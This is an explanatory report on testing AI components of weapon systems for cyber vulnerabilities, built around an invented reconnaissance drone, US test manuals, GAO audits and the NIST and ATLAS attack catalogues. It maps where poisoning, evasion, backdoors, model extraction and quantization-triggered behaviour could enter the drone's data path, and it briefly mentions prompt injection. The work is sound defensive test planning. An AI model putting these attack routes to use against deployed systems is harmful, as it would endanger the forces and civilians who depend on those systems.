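# Cyber vulnerabilities of AI components in weapon systems, and how to test for them

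## How weapons are tested against cyber attack, and what AI changes

Cyber testing of weapons means attacking a weapon's computers, software and data links under controlled conditions, to learn whether the weapon could still carry out its mission if an enemy did the same. It applies to aircraft, ships, missiles and ground vehicles, and to the command systems that direct them. An attack on any of the functions that software controls in these systems can kill people. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, gave examples of these functions in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018): switching a system on and off, targeting a missile, maintaining a pilot's oxygen and flying the aircraft.

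Many newer weapons also contain an AI component, which consists of a model trained on data and the software that feeds and runs it. The component might pick out vehicles in a video feed, steer a boat or sort intelligence reports. It has the weaknesses of the computer it runs on, plus others that come from training. Established cyber testing methods were developed to find the computer's weaknesses. The US Department of Defense, called the Department of War in its recent documents, has published the fullest public account of those methods.

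### Cyber survivability

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could use to get into a system, or to damage the secrecy, correctness or availability of what it holds. Finding and fixing vulnerabilities is necessary, but a commander wants to know more broadly whether the weapon will still do its job under attack. This ability is called *cyber survivability*. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as the ability of warfighting systems to prevent, mitigate, recover from and adapt to cyber events that could affect their mission.

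The Joint Staff, which serves the heads of the US armed forces, explains each part in its *Cyber Survivability Endorsement (CSE) Implementation Guide* (2022). Prevention covers design measures that keep an attacker out or limit the damage, such as access control, encryption and the separation of critical functions from minor ones. Mitigation means detecting and responding to an attack that has got through, while keeping enough of the system working to complete the mission or get home. Recovery means at least partly restoring the system to a known good condition from a trusted source before it has to fight again. Adaptation means updating the other three as threats and missions change. The guide divides the four parts into ten attributes, with six under prevention, two under mitigation and one each under recovery and adaptation.

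The example drone is an invented reconnaissance aircraft with a camera and a model that marks vehicles in the video for a crew on the ground. Encrypting its radio link is prevention. If the model suddenly marks nothing while the drone is over a busy road, and the crew notices and switches to the raw video, that is mitigation. Reloading the drone's software from a trusted copy before the next flight is recovery.

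### Two kinds of testing, and an approval

Developmental testing is meant to find faults and verify their repair while engineers are still designing and building the system. According to the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), the manual that now governs this work, the tests should produce data on the system's ability to prevent harm to critical functions, detect anomalies, determine their cause, report them, enable someone or something to mitigate them, and recover.

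Operational testing comes later and checks whether the weapon is fit for its mission when its intended users operate it in realistic conditions. It is required even if the weapon did well in developmental testing. Under the guidance in force until 2025, the last step was an adversarial assessment, in which a team imitating a real enemy attacked a unit trained and equipped with the system. Evaluators recorded the effect on the unit's mission and how well its defenders coped. An independent Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees operational testing and has its own survivability manual, the Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024).

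Security authorisation is separate from testing, though outsiders easily confuse the two. Under the department's Risk Management Framework, a programme documents its security controls, assessors check them, and an official accepts the remaining risk by signing an authority to operate. Test results inform that decision, but the signature is not evidence that anyone has attacked the system and failed. According to a briefing prepared for NDIA (2021), the US defence industry's association, a system that meets 90 per cent of the framework's controls is not necessarily more survivable than one that meets 70 per cent, because the missing controls may or may not be the ones that protect the mission. The Joint Staff says this problem led to its own guide. In 2015 operational testers were finding the same serious flaws in almost every system, long after developers should have fixed them. The Joint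 Staff blamed requirements documents that specified compliance but set no binding level of cyber performance.

Developmental testing follows a test-fix-test cycle. Testers attack a component and report what they found, the developers repair it, and the testers attack again to check that the repair works and has not created a new vulnerability. Testers run the cycle on single components first and then on larger assemblies. A software release, a design change or a newly discovered attack technique can start it again. *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (Standard, 2025), a briefing by a Pentagon official responsible for this testing, tells programmes that the cycle replaces an older sequence of six numbered phases. Testers must still finish verifying the repairs before the final review that clears a system for operational testing.

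### What the auditors found

The case for this effort rests largely on GAO's 2018 report. Its auditors read the test reports of selected weapons from 2012 to 2017 and found that nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing had vulnerabilities serious enough to endanger the mission. The test teams did not need much skill to exploit them. One team of two people got into a system in an hour and controlled all of it within a day. Another guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A third displayed a message on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. One team worked inside a system unnoticed for several weeks. In another case, testers returned to a system and found that its developers had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities from the previous assessment.

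Some of these figures are more useful as anecdotes than as measurements. A Pentagon test official told GAO that the time needed to break a password means little, since a determined enemy can spend months on it. The systems were also still in development, so developers may have fixed some flaws before units received the weapons. But the tests were short and used limited methods, and GAO thought the known vulnerabilities were probably a fraction of the total.

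Testing has since become more common, but repair has not kept up. CSIAC (2023), a Pentagon information centre for cyber security, summarised a follow-up audit in which GAO found more cyber assessments, but also vulnerabilities that nobody had addressed even though they had turned up in several rounds of testing. GAO's latest *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that fewer major programmes than a year earlier completed key cyber assessments before the decisions those assessments should inform. Among programmes on the Pentagon's rapid acquisition route, 4 of 19 had done the recommended assessments or planned to do them before moving to another route, compared with 3 of 12 the year before. The engine and radar upgrades of the B-52 bomber each plan to hold two key developmental cyber tests after production has started, when repairs are harder and more expensive. GAO measured all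 these programmes against 2020 guidance that the Pentagon has since replaced, and several of them do plan to test, but late.

Oversight of operational testing has shrunk too. A separate GAO audit (2026) recounts that in May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the operational test office to cut staff and any functions not required by law. He expected to save $300 million a year. GAO judged that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Officers at the office told the auditors that they now cover more programmes, often outside their background, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. GAO did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault as a result. Still, AI components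 are entering a testing system that struggles to find ordinary flaws early and get them fixed.

### How a model is trained and run

In ordinary software, a programmer writes down what the computer should do. Nobody could write a usable rule for what a truck looks like from the air in every light and at every angle, so developers have the computer derive one from examples. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023), a proposal from Sandia National Laboratories, divides this work into collecting and labelling data, processing it into a suitable form, and experimenting until the model performs well.

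For the example drone, developers would gather many thousands of aerial pictures and have people draw a box around each vehicle. The model is a formula containing millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. At first these are arbitrary and the output is useless. A training program runs a picture through the formula, measures how far the result is from the boxes people drew, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times over all the training pictures. The developers then test the model on pictures they held back from training. If they are satisfied with the results, they save the parameters in a file and load it onto the aircraft.

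The parameters stay fixed in flight. Software scales each video frame to the expected format and passes it through the formula, which outputs a set of possible vehicles, each with a score between 0 and 1. A few lines of ordinary code then draw a box around each one that scores above a threshold, such as 0.5. Some systems keep collecting data in service, and their developers occasionally retrain the model, for instance when new types of vehicle appear.

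### A bug and a learned weakness

One of the systems in GAO's 2018 report gave each user only the rights their job required, but it sent internal messages unencrypted. An ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password in those messages and log in with them. This is a typical software flaw. A tester who demonstrates the attack once can expect it to work every time. An engineer can find where the encryption is missing and add it, and repeating the attack will show whether the fix worked.

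Suppose nearly all the training pictures for the example drone were taken on sunny days. The vehicles in those pictures have hard-edged shadows, so the detector learned to rely heavily on shadows to recognize vehicles. Under an overcast sky, it misses trucks that any person would see. An enemy who discovers this can wait for overcast weather or hang netting that breaks up the shadow. The enemy doesn't need to enter the system, the code still works as intended, and the logs record only normal frames being processed. The six preventive attributes in the Joint Staff's guide deal mostly with access, transmissions and stored data, and none of them prevents an enemy from manipulating the scene in front of the camera.

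This weakness cannot be patched in the usual sense, because it is spread across a great many parameters and exists because nobody took certain pictures for the training data. Checking the software against the public database of known vulnerabilities, a routine step in developmental testing, will not reveal it, because it is specific to this model and its training data. Reloading the trusted copy of the model during recovery will not remove the weakness either, because that copy also contains it.

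Testers also have to judge an AI component by its error rate. Say the drone's detector misses 30 of 500 vehicles in a test, or 6 per cent. Every detector misses some vehicles, so these misses can't be treated as 30 separate bugs. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be from 4 to 8 per cent, provided that the test pictures resemble what the drone will see on its mission. A single miss under attack therefore proves little, and the tester has to show that the attack raises the rate. It is even harder for the crew to tell an attack from ordinary error. In one of the tests that GAO reviewed for its 2018 report, a Pentagon test team simulated an attack by rebooting the weapon system, and its operators suspected nothing, because unexplained crashes were normal for it. A crew used to a detector that misses 6 per cent of vehicles under normal conditions has the same reason not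 to suspect an attack.

Testers of much conventional equipment take measurements at chosen points and rely on theory to predict performance between them. They also cannot safely do this with learned models. The Pentagon's developmental test office warns in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that these models often show "chaotic changes in response to small input variations" and that no theory exists to support such interpolation. If the example drone finds a truck from 300 metres and from 500, it will probably find it from 400, but testers cannot derive that from the two results.

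Training data determines how an AI component behaves, so it is in effect part of the program, and someone who can alter the data can alter the weapon without touching its code. A tester who receives only the finished system cannot examine much of what went into it. Smith and colleagues argue that testers could assess a system significantly better with access to the training and evaluation data and the developers' design decisions, and that the assessment should ideally begin before deployment.

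Finally, retraining can change every parameter at once. Suppose the developers add overcast pictures to the training data, retrain the example drone's detector and repeat the test. It now misses 25 of the 500 vehicles instead of 30, but 11 of those 25 are vehicles that the previous version found. Conventional patches have side effects too, and one programme told GAO that it was supposed to install patches within 21 days, although testing one fully could take months. But engineers can usually trace which functions a patch affects and concentrate the new tests there. They cannot do this after retraining, and results from the old version are weak evidence about the new one. The developmental test office therefore expects testing to continue after a system enters service.

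Conventional cyber testing is still just as necessary. Smith and colleagues assume that a full conventional assessment will accompany theirs, and they point out that an intruder can subvert a model by replacing its saved file or changing a setting. On the example drone, someone with access to the configuration could raise the detection threshold from 0.5 to 0.99, which would remove most of the boxes from the crew's screen without changing the model.

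## What test policy requires for AI components

Pentagon manuals on testing bind the programmes they cover, while guidebooks and guides are only advisory. A major programme that wants to depart from a manual generally needs approval from the office that issued it. A tester who wants time and money to attack an AI component is therefore in a much stronger position if they can cite a manual.

Three kinds of attack on AI recur in these documents. Poisoning corrupts the data or parameters a model learns from. Evasion changes or stages an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. Model extraction copies a model, or builds a close substitute, from its files or outputs.

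Three manuals are relevant to these attacks. The Department of War's Manual 5000.103, on cyber developmental testing, took effect in February 2026. The Department of Defense's survivability manual, 5000.99, covers all kinds of attack, from shellfire to cyberattacks. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), Manual 5000.101, adds rules for systems that contain AI. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) gives non-binding advice on security authorisation, which is a separate process.

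| Document | Poisoning | Evasion | Model extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of War, 5000.103 (2026) | Testers should consider it | Not named | Testers should consider it |
| Department of Defense, 5000.99 (2024) | Testers should consider it | Not named, but fits under "adversarial AI/data attacks" | Not named |
| Department of Defense, 5000.101 (2024) | Live-fire tests must include it | Live-fire tests must include it | Live-fire tests must include "extraction", with an odd definition |
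| Department of Defense, tailoring guide (2025) | Listed as a threat | Listed as a threat | Listed as a threat |

### Developmental testing

Under the 2026 manual, every programme has a cyber working group that plans its cyber tests. One of the group's early jobs is to describe the attack surface, meaning all the points where an adversary can influence the system or extract something from it. The manual includes a table of examples to help, with one three-line row for AI. The group should consider poisoning of training data and model parameters, "susceptibility of altered analytics and other attacks", and model extraction.

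The manual does not name evasion, the attack that requires no access to the system. It also does not define "altered analytics", and "other attacks" could be read broadly to include evasion. For the electromagnetic spectrum, the group must "identify and evaluate" exposures, but for AI it only has to consider them, which it could do in a brief discussion.

The survivability manual, issued fourteen months earlier by a different office, has a similar row. Its first line covers "adversarial AI/data attacks", with poisoning as the example. Researchers commonly use "adversarial" for evasion, so the older wording is broader. The 2026 row adds model extraction but lacks the phrase that most naturally covers evasion.

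A second table in the Department of War's manual describes 26 types of test, from penetration testing to bug bounties. Cloud services and the radio spectrum each have their own type, but AI does not. A few types come close to covering it. Misuse and abuse testing examines unexpected ways people might use a system. The threat hunting entry mentions automated fuzzing, which feeds a program masses of generated inputs, as a way to set off hidden triggers. That resembles a search for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, but the entry is about software, firmware, compilers and development pipelines.

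A working group that wants to test evasion can still justify it. Test plans must include all the relevant techniques that real adversaries use, and open sources count as evidence of what those are. The government's test team must include specialists in any unusual technology in the system. Planners may not leave out a component because they expect it to fail, so they cannot skip a detector because it is known to be easy to fool. But no specific rule requires the group to test evasion, and the group may have no member who would raise the subject, because the manual requires it to include AI experts only "as appropriate".

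A companion guidebook on cyber developmental testing, whose third version came out in June 2025, was due to give more detail. Standard's July 2025 briefing lists the guidebook's eight chapters and thirteen appendices. Supply chains, commercial cloud services and contracts each have an appendix in the main volume, while Appendix M, on AI-enabled systems, was to be a separate online document, which Standard announced for August 2025. The briefing's worked example, an invented network for emergency vehicles, does not include AI among its testing priorities, so it does not show how a team should handle the AI row.

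The appendix is only advisory, whatever its quality. The 2026 manual's reference list omits both the appendix and the guidebook. It also omits both operational manuals, 5000.99 and 5000.101, although the developmental tests are supposed to supply data for survivability testing. A cyber working group could follow its own manual exactly and not learn that another Pentagon office requires evasion tests on the same system.

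### Operational and live-fire testing

In live-fire testing, testers use real threats against a system to find out what it can survive. The Department of Defense now applies the term to cyber and electromagnetic attacks as well as guns and missiles. For systems with AI, the department requires live-fire tests to include "counter-AI techniques" (poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction). Testers must also consider the larger attack surface created by the system's data, model and sensors.

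For the example drone, this means that testers have to try to fool the detector, copy it and corrupt its training data, as well as fly the drone over ordinary trucks and count the misses.

The manual also gives testers some of what they need. It lists robustness against adversarial inputs, along with accuracy, as a measure of model performance. The programme manager must give testers the training data and the model's technical specifications, which is much of the access that Smith and colleagues argued for. The wider team that plans the tests must include AI experts, and the manual does not qualify this requirement with "as appropriate". Testers also need an independent set of test data that shares no examples with the developers' data and is not shown to the developers. It should contain unfamiliar conditions and allow for false or erroneous inputs.

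Independent data is a good check on optimistic developers, but it is a poor substitute for an attack. A serious adversary would design a pattern to exploit this particular detector's weaknesses, which pictures collected in advance were not made to do, however varied they are.

The glossary also defines two of the listed attacks, extraction and interrogation, as ordinary uses of AI. It defines extraction as retrieving specific information or features from data with AI techniques, which covers pulling place names out of intelligence reports but not stealing a model. It defines interrogation as questioning an AI system to obtain information or responses. The intended meaning is fairly clear because both words appear in a list of attacks, but a contractor could cite the glossary and claim to have met the requirement by showing that the system answers queries. Planners should write the intended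 attacks into the test plan in full.

The manual also sets no pass mark. It doesn't specify how much the attacker should know about the model, how hard the attacker should try, or how many failures are too many. Some of this is unavoidable, because an error rate tolerable in a reconnaissance drone might be unacceptable in a missile. But as a result, two programmes can both report that they tested evasion even if one spent an afternoon on it and the other spent three months.

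A larger gap is that the manual, as issued in December 2024, does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, or to generative AI, which includes language models. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the drone's detector does. The department intends to extend the manual when test procedures for the excluded types mature. Although the manual excludes generative models, it tells planners to allow for one of their faults, hallucinations, which it defines as nonsensical or unfaithful generated content.

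The guidance on developmental testing has the same gap. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because some models are opaque and the number of possible conditions is enormous. It recommends that testers join a project early and supplement physical tests with formal methods, which use rigorous mathematics to check how a system behaves. But it leaves generative AI testing and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later editions.

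A language model in a command post must still be tested. Neither the survivability manual nor the 2026 cyber manual exempts it, and the AI row of the 2026 manual mentions natural language processing. But the manuals give testers very little help. Neither mentions prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in the material a language model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. The same goes for a boat or aircraft that learned to manoeuvre through reinforcement learning. The general duty to test survivability still applies to it, but the specific duty to test evasion does not.

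### Security authorisation

An official who grants a system an authority to operate accepts its remaining security risk, and this decision may be another chance to stop a vulnerable AI component. The Department of Defense's tailoring guide requires the authority only for an AI system's infrastructure layer, which is the hardware and software that host the model. The model goes through a lighter assessment, and the results go into the file that the official reviews. Weapons follow the same process.

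The guide covers the threats much more fully than the rows in the manuals do. For the development stage, it distinguishes between adding bad data to a training set, altering existing data or labels, and tampering with the learning process itself. It also warns that poisoning can plant a backdoor. For systems in use, it lists 23 threats, drawing on ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI that the research organisation MITRE maintains. The list includes evasion and "physical environment access", which in ATLAS means influence over the surroundings from which a system collects its data.

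The recommended protections are less impressive. For all 23 threats, there is a single paragraph listing configuration control, identification requirements, encryption, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring, followed by a long table of standard security controls. These measures make sense against a stolen password or a copied model file, but most of them do nothing against a pattern placed on a truck roof to hide it from a detector. Monitoring might help if someone noticed that the detector had stopped reporting vehicles on a busy road, but by then the attack would already have worked.

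The guide also states that authorising officials are not responsible for the model's performance, although performance results should inform their decisions. This is reasonable for ordinary errors, since a security official has no special expertise to judge whether a 6 per cent miss rate is acceptable. But evasion also shows up as poor performance, so an official could follow the guide and still authorise a drone whose computers are secure but whose detector an enemy can defeat with paint.

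### Who owns deception through a sensor?

Suppose an enemy paints a pattern on the roofs of its trucks, and the example drone's detector stops marking them. Who tests for this depends on whether it is classed as a cyber attack, electronic warfare or camouflage. The Department of Defense's survivability manual allows for separate working groups on cyber, the electromagnetic spectrum and other threats, and each may need its own test plan. If every group thinks the pattern is another group's responsibility, nobody will plan or pay for the test.

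Painting a pattern on a truck to fool a detection model is arguably a cyber attack, because the target is software. A person watching the same video would see the truck, and the pattern works only because of how a trained model turns pixels into bounding boxes. The operational AI manual lists evasion alongside poisoning, and the tailoring guide treats it as a cybersecurity threat. The survivability manual tells cyber testers to cover an attacker who has neither physical nor logical access to the system, which includes someone who only paints the truck. Evasion is also linked to cyber operations in practice, because an enemy can design a more effective pattern with the model's parameters, and stealing those is plainly a cyber operation.

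However, the definitions fit a painted roof badly. The Department of War defines a cyberspace threat as one that acts "through an information system" by unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or denial of service. Someone who paints a roof does not log in to any system. The attack could still count as denial of service if the drone is treated as an information system and its lost detections as a loss of service. The manual's definition of a cyberspace *event* is also much wider, covering any occurrence or condition that may affect a system's behaviour and cause harm. But the survivability manual requires reports on cyber tests to record time at the keyboard, network addresses, ports and privilege levels. None of these apply to a painted roof, so a team that plans its tests around the reporting form is unlikely to consider this kind of attack.

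Spectrum tests are poorly suited to the pattern, although specialists in electronic warfare could claim it because light is electromagnetic. The survivability manual's glossary defines the spectrum as running from zero to infinity, which includes everything a camera can see, and electromagnetic protection as covering any enemy use of the spectrum that degrades friendly forces. Few people would dispute that shining an enemy laser into the drone's camera was a spectrum test. But the manual defines an electromagnetic attack as the use of electromagnetic energy, directed energy or antiradiation weapons, and the paint only reflects sunlight. The measurements that spectrum testers must report, such as the jamming-to-signal ratio, are meaningless for it. The spectrum test in the 2026 cyber manual is no better suited, because it is about waveforms and radio-frequency openings, and its usual tools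 are antennas and software-defined radios.

Camouflage is the oldest of the three answers and in some ways the most sensible. Armies have long painted vehicles to hide them, and a reconnaissance drone must be able to find hidden vehicles. On this view, testers should park painted trucks on the range during ordinary performance testing and count how many the drone misses. That costs little and measures what the commander cares about. The survivability manual covers an enemy's signature management (its control over how visible its forces are to sensors) under lethality testing, which examines whether a weapon has the intended effect on its target. The example drone is unarmed, so that part of the manual does not help with testing it.

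Treating the pattern as camouflage also risks making the test too easy. Range staff can copy an enemy's known nets and paint schemes, so they have little reason to ask for the detector's parameters and compute the pattern that harms it most. But an enemy could compute that pattern, and could change it whenever the developers retrained the model.

Each group could therefore decline the test in good faith. An unarmed system in developmental testing is especially likely to go untested, because the cyber manual does not mention evasion, the spectrum tests mostly cover radio and radar, and lethality tests are for weapons. Attacks that combine several skills can also be missed. For example, an enemy could capture a drone, copy its detector and use the copy to design a pattern for the enemy's own trucks. The cyber team might test whether the model file can be copied, and the range team might test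 standard camouflage, without anyone testing a pattern designed using the copied detector.

It is probably best to share the work and make one group responsible for it. Cyber testers can design the pattern with help from AI specialists, and range staff can put it on vehicles and measure the effect. The cyber working group is the natural choice to take responsibility because it already has to describe the attack surface. The manuals allow this arrangement. The survivability manual requires the risk assessment to include every category of threat relevant to how the system will be used, and its list of categories ends with a general entry for other relevant threats.

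It is harder to settle when evasion testing would happen. Under the policy, live-fire testing begins with single components early in development, so the evasion requirement could take effect while changes are still cheap. But GAO found programmes scheduling key cyber tests after production had started. If developmental testers leave evasion to operational testers, a programme may not learn about the problem until the drones are already in production.

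### The office that has to check

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation issued both 2024 manuals. It approves test strategies and plans for programmes on its oversight list. Under the Department of Defense's survivability manual, the office must receive the final plan for these programmes at least 30 days before a test. It also decides whether a programme may deviate from the rules. Programmes not on the list do not need its approval, so the armed services and agencies that run them largely supervise themselves.

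This office lost staff in the 2025 cuts, and its remaining officers often cover programmes outside their background. That is a particular problem for AI, because a reviewer has to recognise when a plan uses a weak attack to test evasion or follows the glossary's definition of extraction literally. The manuals offer little help with either.

The Secretary of Defense's order to drop functions not required by law could also affect AI testing. Federal statutes govern operational and live-fire testing, but the explicit list of attacks on AI is in a manual that the office can revise and grant exceptions to. No public evidence shows that the office has dropped the list or waived it for a programme. But the Department of Defense also left the office to extend the manual to generative AI and reinforcement learning, and the office now has fewer people to do so.

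## Mapping where an AI component can be attacked

The 2026 manual's three lines on AI don't cover how a cyber working group should describe the attack surface. A practical way is to follow the data from the first training picture to the box on the operator's screen, and then back into the next round of training. At each step, the group asks who could reach the data or the model and what they could do with it.

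The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force, extends the conventional attack surface to include the surroundings that the sensors observe, the supply of training data, and retraining. The study committee thought enemies would most likely reach an AI component by ordinary hacking, so a group that maps only the novel attacks will probably miss the most likely ones.

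### The example drone in full

The example drone, which is invented, carries a video camera and an infrared sensor. An onboard computer scales the frames from both and passes them to the vehicle detector. A fusion program merges the two sets of boxes and gives each vehicle a position on a map. It needs the drone's position for this, which comes from a satellite navigation receiver and an inertial unit. The inertial unit tracks the drone's movement without any outside signal, but its error grows with time. A radio link carries the video and detections to a ground station, where an operator confirms or rejects each detection.

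The contractor built the detector by downloading the parameters, or weights, of a public model that already recognised everyday objects and training that model further on aerial pictures. A separate firm drew the boxes on these pictures. The contractor then converted the finished model to run on the drone's small processor. The drone records its video and detections on a storage card, and the contractor uses some of these recordings to retrain the detector, with the operator's confirmations as labels.

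### Two catalogues of attacks

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) provides the standard vocabulary for describing an attacker. It sorts attacks on predictive models, such as the drone's detector, by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may want to make the model useless or slow (an availability breakdown), make it produce errors that suit the attacker (an integrity violation), or learn secrets about the model or its training data (a privacy compromise, which security staff would call a breach of confidentiality). For generative models, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the model's safeguards.

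The taxonomy lists six attacker capabilities. Four are control over the training data, the model's parameters, the source code, and the inputs the model receives in use. The fifth is query access, the ability to send the model inputs and see its answers. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction under which the attacker can alter training pictures but not their labels. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, a black-box attacker knows almost nothing, and a gray-box attacker falls in between, for example knowing the model's design but not its parameters.

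An enemy who paints a pattern on its trucks controls some of the drone's inputs. If the contractor later trains on video of those trucks, the enemy also controls some of the training data, though not the labels. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the inputs and the training data.

Each attack also has an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion, which testers can cite in a plan. They should describe the attack in words as well, because model poisoning, for example, has three identifiers, depending on the attacker's goal and route. Since June 2025, NIST's website has also carried a notice of an error in Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy, on the page where the list of identifiers begins.

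MITRE ATLAS, the public catalogue behind the threat list in the Pentagon's tailoring guide, gives a step-by-step description of what attackers do. It groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's immediate aims. One tactic, "AI Model Access", covers access ranging from full knowledge of a model's internals to access to the place where its data is collected. The May 2026 version contains 16 tactics and 101 techniques. Each technique has had a maturity level since September 2025, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). "Feasible", for example, means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. A working group can use NIST's terms to define the attacker and ATLAS to check whether anyone has carried out the attack.

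Neither catalogue was written with weapons in mind. The NIST taxonomy leaves attacks on the host computer to conventional cybersecurity, and mentions infrared, radar imaging and lidar only in a parenthesis, as kinds of image. Its real-world evasion cases are civilian, and include people who wore masks or wigs to fool a face check and claim unemployment benefits. In another case, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing elaborate patterns. This case is useful to weapons testers because an enemy may also try simple methods first.

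The taxonomy's black-box attacker is also a poor match for someone attacking a drone. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods can fool a model with fewer than 1,000 queries, but their attacker sends pictures to an online service and reads the answers. An enemy on the ground can show the drone as many trucks as it likes, but it can't see the detection boxes on the operator's screen. It would have to guess what the detector found from how the drone behaves, unless it had captured a drone and could run the detector itself.

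ATLAS includes physical attacks. Its entry on physical countermeasures, reproduced in MITRE D3FEND's *Physical Countermeasures*, covers printed patterns, disguises and decoys, as well as lasers and lamps aimed at sensors. But D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, links attacks to defences through the digital objects they touch, and it has no such object for this technique or for the broader one in MITRE D3FEND's *Physical Environment Access*. One case listed under physical countermeasures by PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes ATLAS data, is a 2020 exercise against a face identification system, a very different task from recognising a truck from the air.

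MITRE ATLAS has recently grown mostly in other areas. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and singles out language models and agents as an area of expansion. The contributors are mainly banks, technology firms and security companies, and the first scenarios for imitating attacks involve chatbots. These additions will help testers of command-post software more than testers of drones.

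### Following the data

The table lists the points of attack in the order the example drone's data passes through them. Someone who controls what the drone films can reach several of these points from outside, even though they appear to require an intruder.

| Point on the path | Attack | Access needed | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Data poisoning | Public picture sets, or the scene being filmed | Lower accuracy, or half of a backdoor |
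| Labelling | Poisoning by false labels | An account or employee at the labelling firm | Detector learns to ignore a type of truck |
| Borrowed weights | Model poisoning | The published file | Backdoor already present when training starts |
| Training pipeline | Poisoning through code | Contractor's servers, or a software library they use | Errors on chosen types of vehicle |
| Model file | Model extraction or replacement | Contractor's storage, an update or a captured drone | A copy to study, or the enemy's model on the drone |
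| Conversion for the drone | Model poisoning | Original weights or conversion software | Bad behaviour that appears only after conversion |
| Sensor | Blinding | Line of sight to the drone | Unusable frames |
| Preprocessing | Tampering with settings | Onboard computer | Frames the detector can't read properly |
| Model | Evasion, or inputs that slow it down | The scene | Missed or false vehicles, late results |
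| Data fusion | False navigation signals, or evasion of one sensor | A transmitter in range, or the scene | Real truck at the wrong position, or dropped |
| Operator display | Altered results, or a flood of decoys | Ground station, or the scene | Operator misses or rejects real trucks |
| Logs | Theft or deletion | Storage card or ground network | List of what the detector misses, or lost evidence |
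| Update path | Poisoning through retraining | The scene, the recordings or the contractor's storage | New weakness in every drone |

The National Academies committee warned that an attacker who sees the training and test data, even without altering it, can use it to work out what will make the system fail in service. Data collection and labelling therefore need protection against copying as well as tampering.

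Borrowed weights are difficult to inspect because they are a long list of numbers. Engineers can often audit open-source code for flaws, but Vassilev and colleagues note that users may not be able to audit weights in the same way. They also describe backdoors designed to survive when a developer retrains only the last few layers of a borrowed model on clean data. Such a backdoor may therefore remain even if the contractor's own aerial pictures are sound.

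Attackers can also target the random numbers used in the training pipeline. Many training programs randomly switch off parts of the model at each step so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack that manipulates this randomness to make the finished model worse at recognising chosen classes. The attack leaves the pictures and labels unchanged, so checking the training data would not reveal it.

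Conversion usually means storing the parameters less precisely, for example as 8-bit whole numbers instead of 32-bit decimals, to save memory and computing time. The rounding errors can make a model easier to fool. Researchers have also shown that an attacker can prepare a language model that seems harmless at full precision but becomes harmful once a user converts it with a common method. This result may not carry over directly to a vehicle detector, but it is a good reason to test the converted file that will fly on the drone rather than rely on tests of the contractor's original.

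In flight, the infrared sensor may protect against paint that fools the camera, but Vassilev and colleagues found that combining several kinds of data does not by itself make a model robust. Attacks on one kind can still succeed, and researchers have built attacks that work on several at once. Much of the recent interest has been in models that combine images with text, so these results are weak evidence of how a camera and an infrared sensor would perform together. The outcome also depends on how the fusion program combines detections. If it keeps a vehicle that either sensor finds, an enemy has to fool both sensors to hide a truck, but only one to create a false truck. Requiring both sensors to agree makes hiding easier and faking harder.

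The update path has the strongest record of real attacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe poisoning attacks on Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. In each case, the attackers supplied bad examples after the first release because they knew the model would keep learning from new data. The example drone is slower to retrain, and people handle the data before retraining. Even so, an enemy who knows the contractor reuses mission video can stage scenes for the drone to record.

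### Rating the points of entry

Standard's briefing includes a form for organizing a long list of possible attacks, which the Air Force's 48th Cyberspace Test Squadron filled in for the briefing's fictional emergency-vehicle network. Each row names an outside entity, its access vector (the way in), and the first component that an attack by that route could affect. It also shows which way the data flows and whether there are access controls by user role, on the network and on files. Each row also has two ratings from 1 to 5, each with a written reason. The technical rating reflects how feasible the attack is, and the threat rating reflects the enemy's skill, based on intelligence.

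The squadron kept its technical and threat ratings separate. The USB ports on its terminals got a technical rating of 1 because someone had disabled them and filled them with epoxy, but a threat rating of 4 because the enemy was good at attacks using removable media. Averaging them would have made an impossible attack look moderately serious.

The threat ratings for the example drone are based on invented intelligence about the enemy. Suppose it jams and spoofs satellite navigation almost every day, intercepts radio links skilfully, and has broken into two defence contractors. It uses nets and decoys, and its universities publish research on adversarial patterns, but nobody has seen such a pattern on a vehicle. It has collected crashed drones, but there is no sign that it has extracted a model from any of them.

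| Outside entity | Access vector | First susceptible component | Data flow | Controls: role / network / file | Technical | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
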